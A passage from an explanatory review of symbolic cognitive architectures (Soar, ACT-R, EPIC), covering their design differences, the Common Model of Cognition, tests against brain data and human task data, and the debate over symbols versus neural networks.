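Suppose a software agent's test fails because a file is missing. Among the reviewed systems, PALADIN would classify the error and look up a way to recover, Shepherd can return to an earlier point and try a repair on a separate branch, and Reflexion reflects on a failed attempt and uses the lesson in the next one. Soar links these steps, because an impasse opens a substate and chunking stores the substate's result as a rule. Fan and Lan argue that without this link, an agent may make changes before the diagnosis is checked, or store a lesson without the conditions that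 make it safe to reuse.

Soar does not always work this well. Its learned rules can be too general, and large programs such as TacAir-Soar ran with chunking turned off. CogRec, which is not among the reviewed systems, runs on Soar and so does connect an impasse to a stored rule, but it takes the rule's conditions from a language model's explanation.

Fan and Lan started with six missing combinations but dropped one, on choosing and repairing stored skills, after finding that a recent system called GraSP already had every part of it. The other five include those in the table for ACT-R and Soar. A single coder assigned the grades, which are provisional, and the sample of systems is limited, so a combination missing from it may exist elsewhere.

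They also do not claim that the missing combinations would improve an agent. They propose adding the Soar combination to an existing agent and comparing the result with systems such as PALADIN and Shepherd. They would consider the combination a failure if it misdiagnosed errors, damaged the original state, learned unsafe rules or did not reduce repeated failures.

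## What the three architectures share and where they differ

Soar, ACT-R and EPIC have the same basic design. Rules test and change a working memory made of symbols, in cycles that stand for about 50 milliseconds of human thought. The main differences come down to five choices:

| | Soar | ACT-R | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What working memory can hold | a graph of any size | one memory chunk in each of a fixed set of buffers | no fixed limit |
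| What happens on each cycle | one operator, which many rules propose, compare and apply | one rule | every matching rule |
| How the system settles a tie | preferences, then an impasse and a substate | learned utilities plus noise | no ties, because the modeler writes any needed order into the rules |
| How it learns rules | chunking, from a whole substate | production compilation, from two rules in sequence | it doesn't |
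| How it stores facts | semantic memory and episodic memory | one declarative memory | one long-term memory, which the modeler fills |

### What each choice costs

Laird considers working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R. When an ACT-R model has more intermediate results than its buffers can hold, it has to store them in declarative memory and recall them later, which takes time and can fail. *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar*, by Jones, Lebiere and Crossman, gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To clear a disk out of the way, the player has to know which peg is the spare. An ACT-R model needs one rule to request this fact and another to use it once it arrives, while a Soar model can keep the fact in working memory and needs only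 one rule. Jones and colleagues think even a slightly experienced player would simply know the spare peg, but an ACT-R model could skip the recall only with a separate rule for each of the six combinations of starting peg and destination.

Soar doesn't limit the size of working memory. Some Soar programs keep hundreds of items within reach of their rules, which is implausible for a person, and Laird notes that Soar is less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory. A researcher who wants human limits in Soar has to add them. ACT-R does limit working memory, but its users have added buffers for particular tasks, such as language processing. This makes the models more capable, but a limit on memory explains less if a modeler can raise it.

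Because ACT-R fires one rule at a time, a decision can take several steps. Suppose an agent should eat if it is hungry and drink if it is thirsty, but eat first if it is both. In Soar this takes three rules, two that propose the actions and one that prefers eating. An ACT-R model that keeps these facts in declarative memory first tries to recall that it is hungry and, if that fails, tries to recall that it is thirsty. Each further option adds another recall. Jones and colleagues describe a way to avoid the extra recalls. If the modeler declares "hungry" and "thirsty" to be slightly similar, partial matching can return "thirsty" when a request for "hungry" finds no exact match. This works only if a single request can cover all the options.

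Soar can select only one operator at a time, which causes trouble when an operator has several actions that take different numbers of rounds of rule firing. The first action to finish may change the situation so that the operator no longer applies, and Soar then drops the operator before the other actions are complete. Programmers avoid this by giving each action its own operator, but then actions they wanted to happen together happen one after another. EPIC does not have this limit, but a modeler has to write executive rules that keep tasks from interfering with one another.

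Soar and ACT-R also handle ties differently. ACT-R has nothing like Soar's impasse, and according to Laird this lack makes planning and reasoning about one's own thinking harder to achieve.

Neither Soar nor ACT-R lets its rules read the numbers that influence its choices. An agent can judge a memory's activation only indirectly, for instance by how long recall takes. Laird suggests that rules might be allowed to read a recalled chunk's activation as a rough measure of confidence. He is more doubtful about letting rules change it, because doing so would interfere with the process that computes it.

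As for learning rules, Soar's immediate method suits an agent, and ACT-R's gradual one suits a model of a person.

Laird considers the difference in how the architectures store facts the least fundamental. Whenever an ACT-R model clears a buffer, ACT-R saves the chunk that was in it. But ACT-R has nothing like Soar's episodic memory. It saves the contents of each buffer separately and keeps no record of what the other buffers held at the time, so a model can't easily recall a past situation. A modeler can write the time into each chunk, but this takes extra steps and still doesn't capture the whole situation. ACT-R can, however, blend memories by returning an average of all the chunks that fit a request, weighted by their activation.

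Jones and colleagues conclude that the two architectures have sometimes gone to opposite extremes, and that the human mind probably lies somewhere in between. Laird sketches a compromise that combines Soar's operators with a small working memory and an extra buffer for describing an impasse. It is unclear whether this would be enough for the complex reasoning that Soar can do now.

### The Common Model of Cognition

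In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what they thought the architectures agreed on. Laird develops Soar and Lebiere ACT-R. Rosenbloom, who had helped create Soar, had since built a newer architecture called Sigma. They first called their proposal a standard model of the mind, and it later became the Common Model of Cognition. In Laird's summary, its main claims are:

- A mind has five fixed parts: perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory and motor control. Learning changes what the memories contain, but not the parts or the links between them.
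- The parts run independently and exchange information through working memory, except for a direct link between perception and motor control.
- On each cycle, procedural memory selects and carries out a single action, which takes a person about 50 milliseconds.
- Planning, language and other complex thinking come from long sequences of these cycles, with no special modules for them.

The Common Model leaves open the points on which Soar and ACT-R disagree. An action may be one rule or a collection of rules, and working memory may be a few buffers or a large graph. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to add emotion, language and the monitoring of one's own thinking. EPIC fits the model only partly, because it doesn't select a single action on each cycle.

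The case for a standard model of the mind rests heavily on separate projects having arrived at similar designs. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the standard of evidence for this convergence is high enough. The history of the three systems supports their doubt, since all three descend partly from Newell's work and their developers have borrowed from each other. Soar's semantic memory uses ACT-R's activation formula, and ACT-R's hand and speech modules follow EPIC's. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among systems with no common history.

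*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) lists three ways in which the analogy between a standard model of the mind and the Standard Model of particle physics breaks down: the mind model has no obvious symmetry laws to make it predictive, researchers may not agree on which elements belong in it, and there is no usual level of detail for describing them. It also warns that making the model too precise too early could push aside promising approaches.

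### Testing the model on the brain

In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested the Common Model with functional MRI scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The researchers matched the model's parts to brain regions and used the links between the parts to predict which regions should influence which others.

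They then compared the Common Model with six layouts that neuroscientists had already proposed. In three of these the regions form a hierarchy, and in the other three they communicate through a central hub. The Common Model explained the data far better than any of the six, both on each of the seven tasks and on all of them together.

This test could have counted against the model, but Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom were among the seven people who carried it out. The model was also compared with only six alternatives. Five regions allow 20 one-way links, and therefore more than a million possible networks, so a better one may exist.

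Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, acknowledged this problem and analyzed the same data without choosing a layout in advance. They used Granger causality, which identifies regions whose past activity helps predict the later activity of others. The resulting network shared many, but not all, of its connections with the Common Model. The model also gave the best account of brain activity in people at rest (Sibert, Stocco and Hake, 2021, *The structured mind at rest*). Stocco took part in all three studies, so a test by an independent group would add more than another from the same one. Results of this kind also can't help anyone choose between Soar and ACT-R, because both fit the Common Model.

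### Checking models before they run

The Common Model could also serve as a shared language for verifying programs. A model checker works through the states a program can reach, so it can prove, for example, that the program always stops. Ganeriwala and colleagues wrote small models of a hungry and thirsty agent, the fan effect experiment and the water-jug puzzle in both ACT-R and Soar. They then used the Common Model as a guide to translate the models by hand into state machines for a checker called nuXmv. A state machine lists the possible states and the steps between them.

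The hungry and thirsty agent has only four combinations of needs, so a person can see that it always ends up neither hungry nor thirsty. In a larger program, checking where the agent ends up could catch mistakes like the gap that Wray and Laird found only by accident in their block-stacking rules.

Ganeriwala and colleagues have not yet run the automated verification, and they left out ACT-R's random recall and Soar's chunking, which are hard to express in this form. Translating even toy models by hand was tedious and error-prone, so they plan to build a compiler to do it.

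### Four models of an air traffic controller

Researchers seldom test rival architectures on the same task with the same human data. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded one such comparison, the Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project, which BBN Technologies moderated. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) lists the four systems in the first round: ACT-R, EPIC-Soar, COGNET/iGEN and D-COG.

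EPIC-Soar combines EPIC's simulated eyes and hands with Soar's rules. Rosbe, Chong and Kieras (2001), in *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints*, call this a "mind transplant" because Soar replaced EPIC's rule processor. The two programs ran side by side. EPIC sent Soar information from the simulated eyes and hands, and Soar ran for one decision cycle and sent back any movement commands. EPIC then carried them out.

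The hybrid still did not forget as people do. Rosbe and colleagues point out that people forget by default and must work to remember, while Soar keeps an item until something removes it. They therefore applied ACT-R's base-level activation to part of Soar's working memory and deleted any item in that part whose activation fell below a threshold. They kept goals out of this part so that the model would not forget what it was doing. They also stored each feature of a plane separately, so the model could remember where a plane was but forget which way it was flying.

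The task was a simplified form of air traffic control. The controller accepted planes into a central airspace, welcomed them and handed them over to a neighboring controller as they left. A plane that the controller didn't deal with in time turned red, which added 50 penalty points. In one condition, the controller had to work out what each plane needed from lists of text messages. In the other, the planes changed color to show it. With color, the EPIC-Soar model had less to read, remember and infer, which made the task easier.

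According to Gluck and Young, all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data. Rosbe and colleagues were more cautious about their own model, which ran so slowly that they managed only one trial per condition. On the scenarios that the modelers had received for tuning, its scores tended to fall within the range of people's scores but did not match their averages or spread. Without color, even its best score was much worse than the best person's. Its workload ratings were also higher without color, as people's were, but they were calculated from values that the modelers had made up. Because four quite different systems could all follow the trends, the first round gave little reason to prefer one over another.

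The second round converted the software to a military standard, and the third added learning. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Pew, 2019), a reissue of a conference summary from the early 2000s, describes the third round's design. Controllers now also had to accept or reject pilots' requests to change altitude, and to learn from experience which requests to accept. The right answer depended on remaining fuel, aircraft size and turbulence, each of which had two possible values, making eight cases. For some participants one property determined the answer, for others one property determined it with exceptions, and for the rest there was no rule, so they had to learn each case. Ninety people took part, ten in each combination of these three conditions and three levels of other work.

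The modelers received the human learning data while they were still developing their models, so everyone expected good fits. The transfer test, which came after the learning trials, was harder. The modelers did not see its human results in advance, so a model could clearly fail. But Gluck and Pew's summary mentions the comparison without giving the scores, so it does not show which of the four models predicted best.

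The EPIC-Soar model reused a Soar program for learning categories, which learned much faster than people because Soar kept every rule it had learned. The model's developers tried two remedies. One was to make the program consider irrelevant features of the situation, as many participants said they had done. The developers reported good fits and predictions with this version. The other remedy was to apply activation to learned rules too, so that the program could forget them. By then the hybrid had parts from all three architectures and was renamed EASE, for Elements of ACT-R, Soar and EPIC.

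Forgetting slowed learning on the two harder kinds of category and brought it closer to people's, but it hardly changed the easiest kind. This fit used ACT-R's usual settings, except that each use of a rule had to count as seven rehearsals. Considering irrelevant features is a change in the program's knowledge, while forgetting rules is a change in the architecture. Both made the learning curves more like people's, so the curves alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Testing people after a break in practice might help decide. After a day without practice, the version that forgets makes more errors and then relearns faster than it first learned, but AMBR collected no human data on this.

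## The dispute over symbols and general intelligence

Soar, ACT-R and EPIC differ on how rules compete, what people forget and how skills form, but all three assume that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. Critics have attacked that assumption since the 1980s, and some have also questioned whether such flexible programs count as theories. The success of large neural networks, which learn without hand-written rules, has greatly intensified the dispute over symbols.

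### Two claims in one hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Such a system holds expressions, which are structures built from symbols, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. The symbols are physical patterns, so the system could be a computer or a brain.

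An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. In the addition example, the token "7" designates what the system has stored about seven. If an expression designates a process, the system can interpret the expression by carrying out the process. Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can designate any expression at all, that every process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it, and that an expression stays the same until something changes or deletes it.

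By general intelligent action they meant action with the scope that people show. In any real situation, the system's behavior suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. Their sentence therefore makes two claims:

- *Sufficiency*: any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organized so that it is generally intelligent.
- *Necessity*: any generally intelligent system will prove, when someone analyzes it, to be a physical symbol system.

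A generally intelligent program made of rules and symbols would show that symbol systems can be intelligent, but not that intelligence requires symbols. A generally intelligent system without symbols would show that they are not required, though symbol systems might still be capable of general intelligence.

Newell and Simon supported the sufficiency claim with AI programs, such as chess programs that had gone from legal play to competing with serious amateurs. They supported the necessity claim with evidence from psychology, where symbol-manipulating programs had reproduced much of how people solve problems. They also counted the lack of a specific rival hypothesis as evidence. The older schools of psychology, behaviorism and Gestalt theory, had never shown that their mechanisms were enough for complex tasks.

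The evidence that symbols are necessary for general intelligence was weaker than the evidence that they are sufficient. A program that solves problems as people do shows that symbols can explain the behavior, but something else might explain it too. The lack of a rival could count as evidence only until someone built one.

Sufficiency may have the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* cites an argument by David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory count as symbols, anyone who isn't a dualist or a mystic has to accept sufficiency. On this reading, a neural network running on an ordinary computer confirms the hypothesis. But Newell and Simon were making a claim about the architecture of intelligent machines, which they distinguished from the general point that a universal computer can carry out any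 computation someone can specify.

### What became of Soar's eleven hypotheses

Newell and colleagues closed their 1987 report with eleven hypotheses about the architecture of general intelligence. The first is only the necessity half of the older claim, that a general intelligence must be a symbolic system. Nothing Soar did could test it, because a symbolic program cannot show that other kinds of program would fail. Later versions of Soar do bear on most of the others, and Laird's 2022 description makes it possible to check them:

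| Hypothesis in 1987 | Soar in 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. A general intelligence must be a symbolic system | mostly kept, but numbers bias choices and recall, and one module works on images and 3D scenes |
| 2. A symbolic goal system maintains control | kept |
| 3. Declarative knowledge has a single elementary representation | kept for symbols, which still form graphs, but not for images and scenes |
| 4. Problem spaces organize all goal-directed behavior | kept as a way to organize knowledge, though Soar no longer selects them |
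| 5. Production systems suit all long-term knowledge | given up, since semantic and episodic memory are separate |
| 6. Any decision can become an object of deliberate attention | kept, through impasses |
| 7. All goals arise automatically from impasses | kept for substates, but a task's goals can be ordinary items in working memory |
| 8. Any amount of knowledge can bear on any decision | kept, through preferences |
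| 9. The weak methods are the basic methods of intelligence | no direct test |
| 10. Weak methods arise from knowledge of the task | kept |
| 11. Chunking is the general learning mechanism | given up, since Soar also has reinforcement and episodic learning |

Newell and colleagues thought that almost everyone in AI accepted the first two hypotheses, and that the tenth was unique to Soar. They also listed abilities that Soar still lacked, such as learning from examples or by reading. They expected to add most of these without major extensions to the architecture, but memory and learning turned out to need such extensions.

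The failure carries some weight because Soar's developers tried hard to avoid it. In 1991, Rosenbloom and colleagues wrote that they first looked for a way to get any new ability out of the existing mechanisms, and considered a new mechanism only if there was no appropriate way. The single memory and the single learning method were therefore tested for a long time by people who wanted them to work. Operators, impasses and substates, which control what Soar does next, survived the same test.

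Soar's developers gave up uniformity, the idea that one long-term memory and one way of learning would be enough. This doesn't count against symbols, because the semantic and episodic memories they added hold the same kind of symbol structures as working memory.

### Telling the theory from the program

A theory that can drop two of its main hypotheses and keep its name raises the question of what would refute it. Newell took his answer from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists should judge a whole research program over time, by whether its changes lead to new discoveries or only patch up failures. They should not reject a theory at its first wrong prediction.

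In *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programmes* (2006), Cooper checked Newell's defense of Soar against the histories of Soar and ACT-R. Both had developed broadly as Lakatos recommended, but both had also changed in ways that were pseudoscientific by his criteria, Soar more often than ACT-R. Cooper concluded that the defense did not hold up in practice. In *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007), Cooper was more encouraging, arguing that an architecture no experiment can directly refute may still develop scientifically if its researchers broadly follow Lakatos's principles.

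Cooper and Tim Shallice had raised a more basic problem in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). A program must specify many details before it can run, and only some belong to the theory. If nobody can say which, a good fit to human data might come from a detail that no one meant as a claim about the mind. Cooper and Shallice judged Soar "ill specified" as a psychological theory and concluded that it failed as a unified theory when tested.

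One of their objections concerned people doing two tasks at once. Newell had modeled quick responses in a fixed style, with a few simple operators that attend to a signal, comprehend it and intend a response, one after another. Cooper and Shallice argued that in such a model a second task would inevitably slow the main one by up to 120 milliseconds, and that the human data showed no such delay.

Lallement and John (1998), in *Cognitive Architecture and Modeling Idiom*, tested this by writing the program. They used the task that Kieras and Meyer had modeled in EPIC, in which people keep a cursor on a target and press a button when an arrow appears. Their Soar model, written in Newell's style, came within 10% of people's results on average for both tracking and response time. So did the EPIC model and a third model in an experimental version of Soar.

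The Soar model avoided the delay because Soar can select an operator and apply it later. For example, the model selected a joystick movement while the hand was still busy. Two cycles later the eye had left the cursor, so the model dropped the movement and went back to watching the cursor. An earlier version that did not use this separation between selecting and applying had twice the tracking error.

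Cooper and Shallice were therefore wrong about what Soar could do, but their mistake supports their complaint about the gap between theory and code, because the result depended on a detail that careful readers of the theory had not recognized as important. Lallement and John agreed that this gap existed and found it in individual models too. In the EPIC model, for example, one rule skips a step when the same arrow appears twice in a row, which cuts 25 milliseconds from the average response time.

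All three models also used EPIC's simulated eyes and hands, which accounted for most of the response time. The rule processor held up the response for only 20 to 30% of the total. The close fits are therefore weak evidence about whether people choose actions as Soar does or as EPIC does.

In a 1992 commentary on Newell's book, Earl Hunt and Duncan Luce called Soar a world view rather than a theory, partly because two modelers could write two different Soar models of the same task. Lallement and John accept the point, but reply that an architecture combined with a fixed modeling style leaves far fewer possible models. This reply holds only if modelers keep to one style across many tasks, which the architecture does not require. Another commentary, by Kim Vicente and Alex Kirlik, objected that Soar neglected perception. Soar's users later answered part of this objection by connecting Soar to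 EPIC's perceptual and motor processors.

Cooper, Fox and colleagues (1996), in *A systematic methodology for cognitive modelling*, proposed a way to address the gap between theory and code. They rewrote Soar as a readable specification precise enough for a computer to run. This let them change how working memory functions and observe the effect in three experiments. The work has to be redone whenever the architecture changes, and Soar has changed a great deal since.

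### Learned and graded representations

Connectionists objected to the symbols themselves. In the mid-1980s David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues trained networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Such a network stores its knowledge in weights spread over many units and learns by adjusting them slightly. It can respond in a graded way to a case that partly fits, whereas a rule either matches or doesn't. Nobody has to decide in advance how the network should represent the world, but someone had to do so for the eight puzzle.

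Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that these networks lacked an ability essential to thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts in different places. A symbol system has this ability by design, while a network might learn one sentence and not the other. They argued that a network guaranteed to handle both would just be a way of implementing a symbol system.

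Soar's developers were less hostile to neural networks. Rosenbloom and colleagues divided the mind by time scale, with neurons below about 10 milliseconds and symbols from there up to about 10 seconds. They thought symbols might well run on networks, but that models of the neural level would need the organization of the symbolic level before they could perform complex tasks.

ACT-R had already moved some way toward connectionism, since its activations and utilities are graded and learned. In 1993 Lebiere and Anderson tried to build a connectionist implementation of ACT-R, called ACT-RN. A memory chunk was a pattern of connections between groups of units, with one group for each slot and one for the chunk's identity. A rule was a unit that opened a path between the current goal and a memory when the goal had the right content. Copying a pattern along this path replaced explicit variables.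 *SAL* (Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues, 2008) instead joined ACT-R to a separate neural architecture, Leabra.

Anderson and Lebiere also tried to compare the two traditions on the broad terms that Newell had wanted. Newell had drawn up two overlapping lists of things that a theory of the mind must explain. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere condensed them into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell Test, and graded ACT-R alongside "classical" connectionism, meaning networks in the tradition of Rumelhart and McClelland:

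| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | mixed | better |
| Speed comparable to people's | worse | best |
| Useful, adaptive behavior | better | better |
| A vast store of knowledge | worse | mixed |
| Coping with errors and the unexpected | mixed | better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | worse | mixed |
| Natural language | better | worse |
| Self-awareness | worse | worse |
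| Learning | better | better |
| Development in childhood | better | worse |
| Evolution | worst | worst |
| Fit with the brain | best | worse |

The grades rank each theory's results only against its own other results. Every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so the table doesn't show that connectionism beat ACT-R on language. The test points to where each theory needs work, but it cannot settle the dispute. Anderson and Lebiere first planned to grade ACT-R alone. When reviewers persuaded them to include a rival, they thought it improper to grade their own theory in competition with it.

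Anderson and Lebiere traced connectionism's weaknesses to its rejection of a symbolic level. They doubted that connectionist networks could produce long, organized sequences of actions, and noted that each network tended to do a single task. ACT-R's grade for language was poor partly because it was unclear whether it could process sentences as fast as people do.

In 2022, Laird graded Soar on nine of Newell's criteria and six others, giving it eight marks of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no". The two "no" marks were for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge, and language and learning were among those marked "partial". Laird added that a harsher judge might lower many of the marks to "partial", because an ability that works in a few agents may not extend to every task. Soar seemed most to lack the ability to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and grow into a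 broadly capable agent. Rosie, the agent that learns from instruction, makes little progress without a person closely guiding it.

### Connecting symbols to the world

Another objection concerns where symbols get their meaning. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a pure symbol system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad concluded that some symbols must be grounded, meaning connected to things in the world through nonsymbolic abilities such as recognizing a shape.

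Under Newell and Simon's definition, a symbol designates an object only if it lets the system affect that object or behave in ways that depend on it. But people wrote the descriptions that early Soar programs worked with. In the eight puzzle, a person had already decided what counted as a tile and which cells were adjacent.

Soar now has a spatial-visual system that stores images and three-dimensional scenes in non-symbolic form. Rules send it requests, and it returns symbols stating, for example, that one object is to the left of another. It can also work on imagined objects. In one of Laird's examples, a person asks the agent to picture the word WOW and turn it upside down. The system rotates the image, identifies it as MOM and puts that word in working memory so that rules can look up its meaning. On a robot, it helps the agent keep track of an object that the robot's arm is hiding from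 the camera.

This grounds the symbols, but Soar does not learn the grounding. Laird notes that Soar has no built-in ability to learn perceptual categories, so the link between a camera image and the symbol "box" has to come from elsewhere. Neural networks learn such links from examples, and a robot that runs Soar can use one for its vision, so the two approaches work well together in answering at least this objection.

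### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the task into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. Those programs were eventually overtaken by search and learning, two general methods that could use ever more computing power. A program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and statistical learning beat speech recognition programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

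The lesson clearly applies to programs like TacAir-Soar, which has grown to more than 8,000 rules, all based on what its programmers learned from pilots and manuals. It applies less clearly to the Soar architecture itself, which contains no knowledge of any task and both searches and learns. Newell and Simon's second hypothesis, proposed in 1976, was that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying structures until one of them is a solution.

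More computing power does not help Soar much, because chunking turns reasoning that the system can already do into faster rules. With more time, R1-Soar could have practiced on more orders, but it would never have discovered a fact about a computer part that nobody had described to it. Soar's reinforcement learning and episodic memory do take in new information, but usually through descriptions that a programmer designed. Newell and Simon also saw intelligence as a way to save computation. They wrote that for a system with limited resources, it consists in making wise choices about what to do next, whereas the methods that won in Sutton's examples used computation freely.

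Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, replied to Sutton within days that people were still building in knowledge by designing the structure of the networks and choosing the data. One such design feature lets an image recognizer identify an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected to the enormous amounts of computing and energy required. His first point has lost some force, because developers now use much the same kind of network for text, images and program code. The networks still take in a huge amount of human knowledge, but it comes from training data that people wrote for other reasons.

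Sutton's argument is mostly irrelevant to researchers who want to explain the human mind. A network that must be trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime may outperform ACT-R and still be a worse account of how a person learns to add.

### What large neural networks change

As of late 2026, large neural networks can hold conversations in unrestricted language, write and repair large programs, and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Soar, ACT-R and EPIC never came close to these abilities. Laird wrote in 2022 that even Rosie, the best example of a Soar agent that uses language, could not process unrestricted language. The networks do best on several of the criteria on which Anderson and Lebiere rated connectionism's results as weak, including vast knowledge and the ability to combine it. Their success also counts against the 1991 expectation that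 neural models would need a symbolic level of organization before they could do complex tasks, unless the networks acquired such a level in training.

Explicit symbols remain important in the work these networks do. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a theorem and its proof are both expressions in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks by fixed rules that the proof establishes the theorem. A network can then guess freely, because a wrong guess wastes time but the kernel will reject it. Program code has weaker protection, since a compiler rejects malformed code and tests catch some of the other errors. NL2GenSym used Soar itself as a test of this kind.

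Researchers disagree about what the networks mean for the claim of necessity. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the training method behind them, has argued for decades that thought does not consist of manipulating symbolic expressions. In his view, words go into a network and come out of it, but everything in between is patterns of activity across many units. If he is right, and if such a network is generally intelligent, then the claim of necessity is false.

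Others think that the networks have become symbol systems, at least in part. In 2025, Taylor Webb, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported symbol-like processing inside a large language model. They gave the model sequences that follow a pattern such as ABA, in which the first and third items are the same, and traced how it continued them. Early parts of the network converted each item into its role, A or B. Middle parts predicted which role came next, and later parts retrieved the item that filled it. This is close to what a production rule does with variables, though nobody had programmed it. But the evidence comes from a narrow family of tasks and does not show that the model writes an essay in the same way.

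In 2024, Paul Smolensky and colleagues designed a language for writing production systems and a compiler that turns any program in it into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can therefore run a production system exactly, though this does not show that training a transformer produces one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of purely neural AI, counts it as a success for the symbolic approach when a language model writes code and has a computer run it.

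Newell and Simon's definition helps to separate these arguments. When a language model reasons step by step in writing, the text consists of discrete symbols, remains unchanged and can guide what the model does next. It therefore resembles the evolving collection of symbol structures in their definition. But Newell and Simon also required every process in the machine to have an expression that designates it. In Soar, a rule is an expression that the architecture interprets, while nothing a language model writes designates the computation that its weights carry out. The network alone fails the strict definition, but it comes closer when combined with a computer that runs the code it writes.

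However, counting the computer as part of the system does not show that general intelligence requires a symbol system. People also rely on written proofs and programs, but Newell and Simon's claim was about the mind that uses them. Findings like those of Webb and Cohen could support the claim more directly if researchers found the same mechanisms across everything the networks can do.
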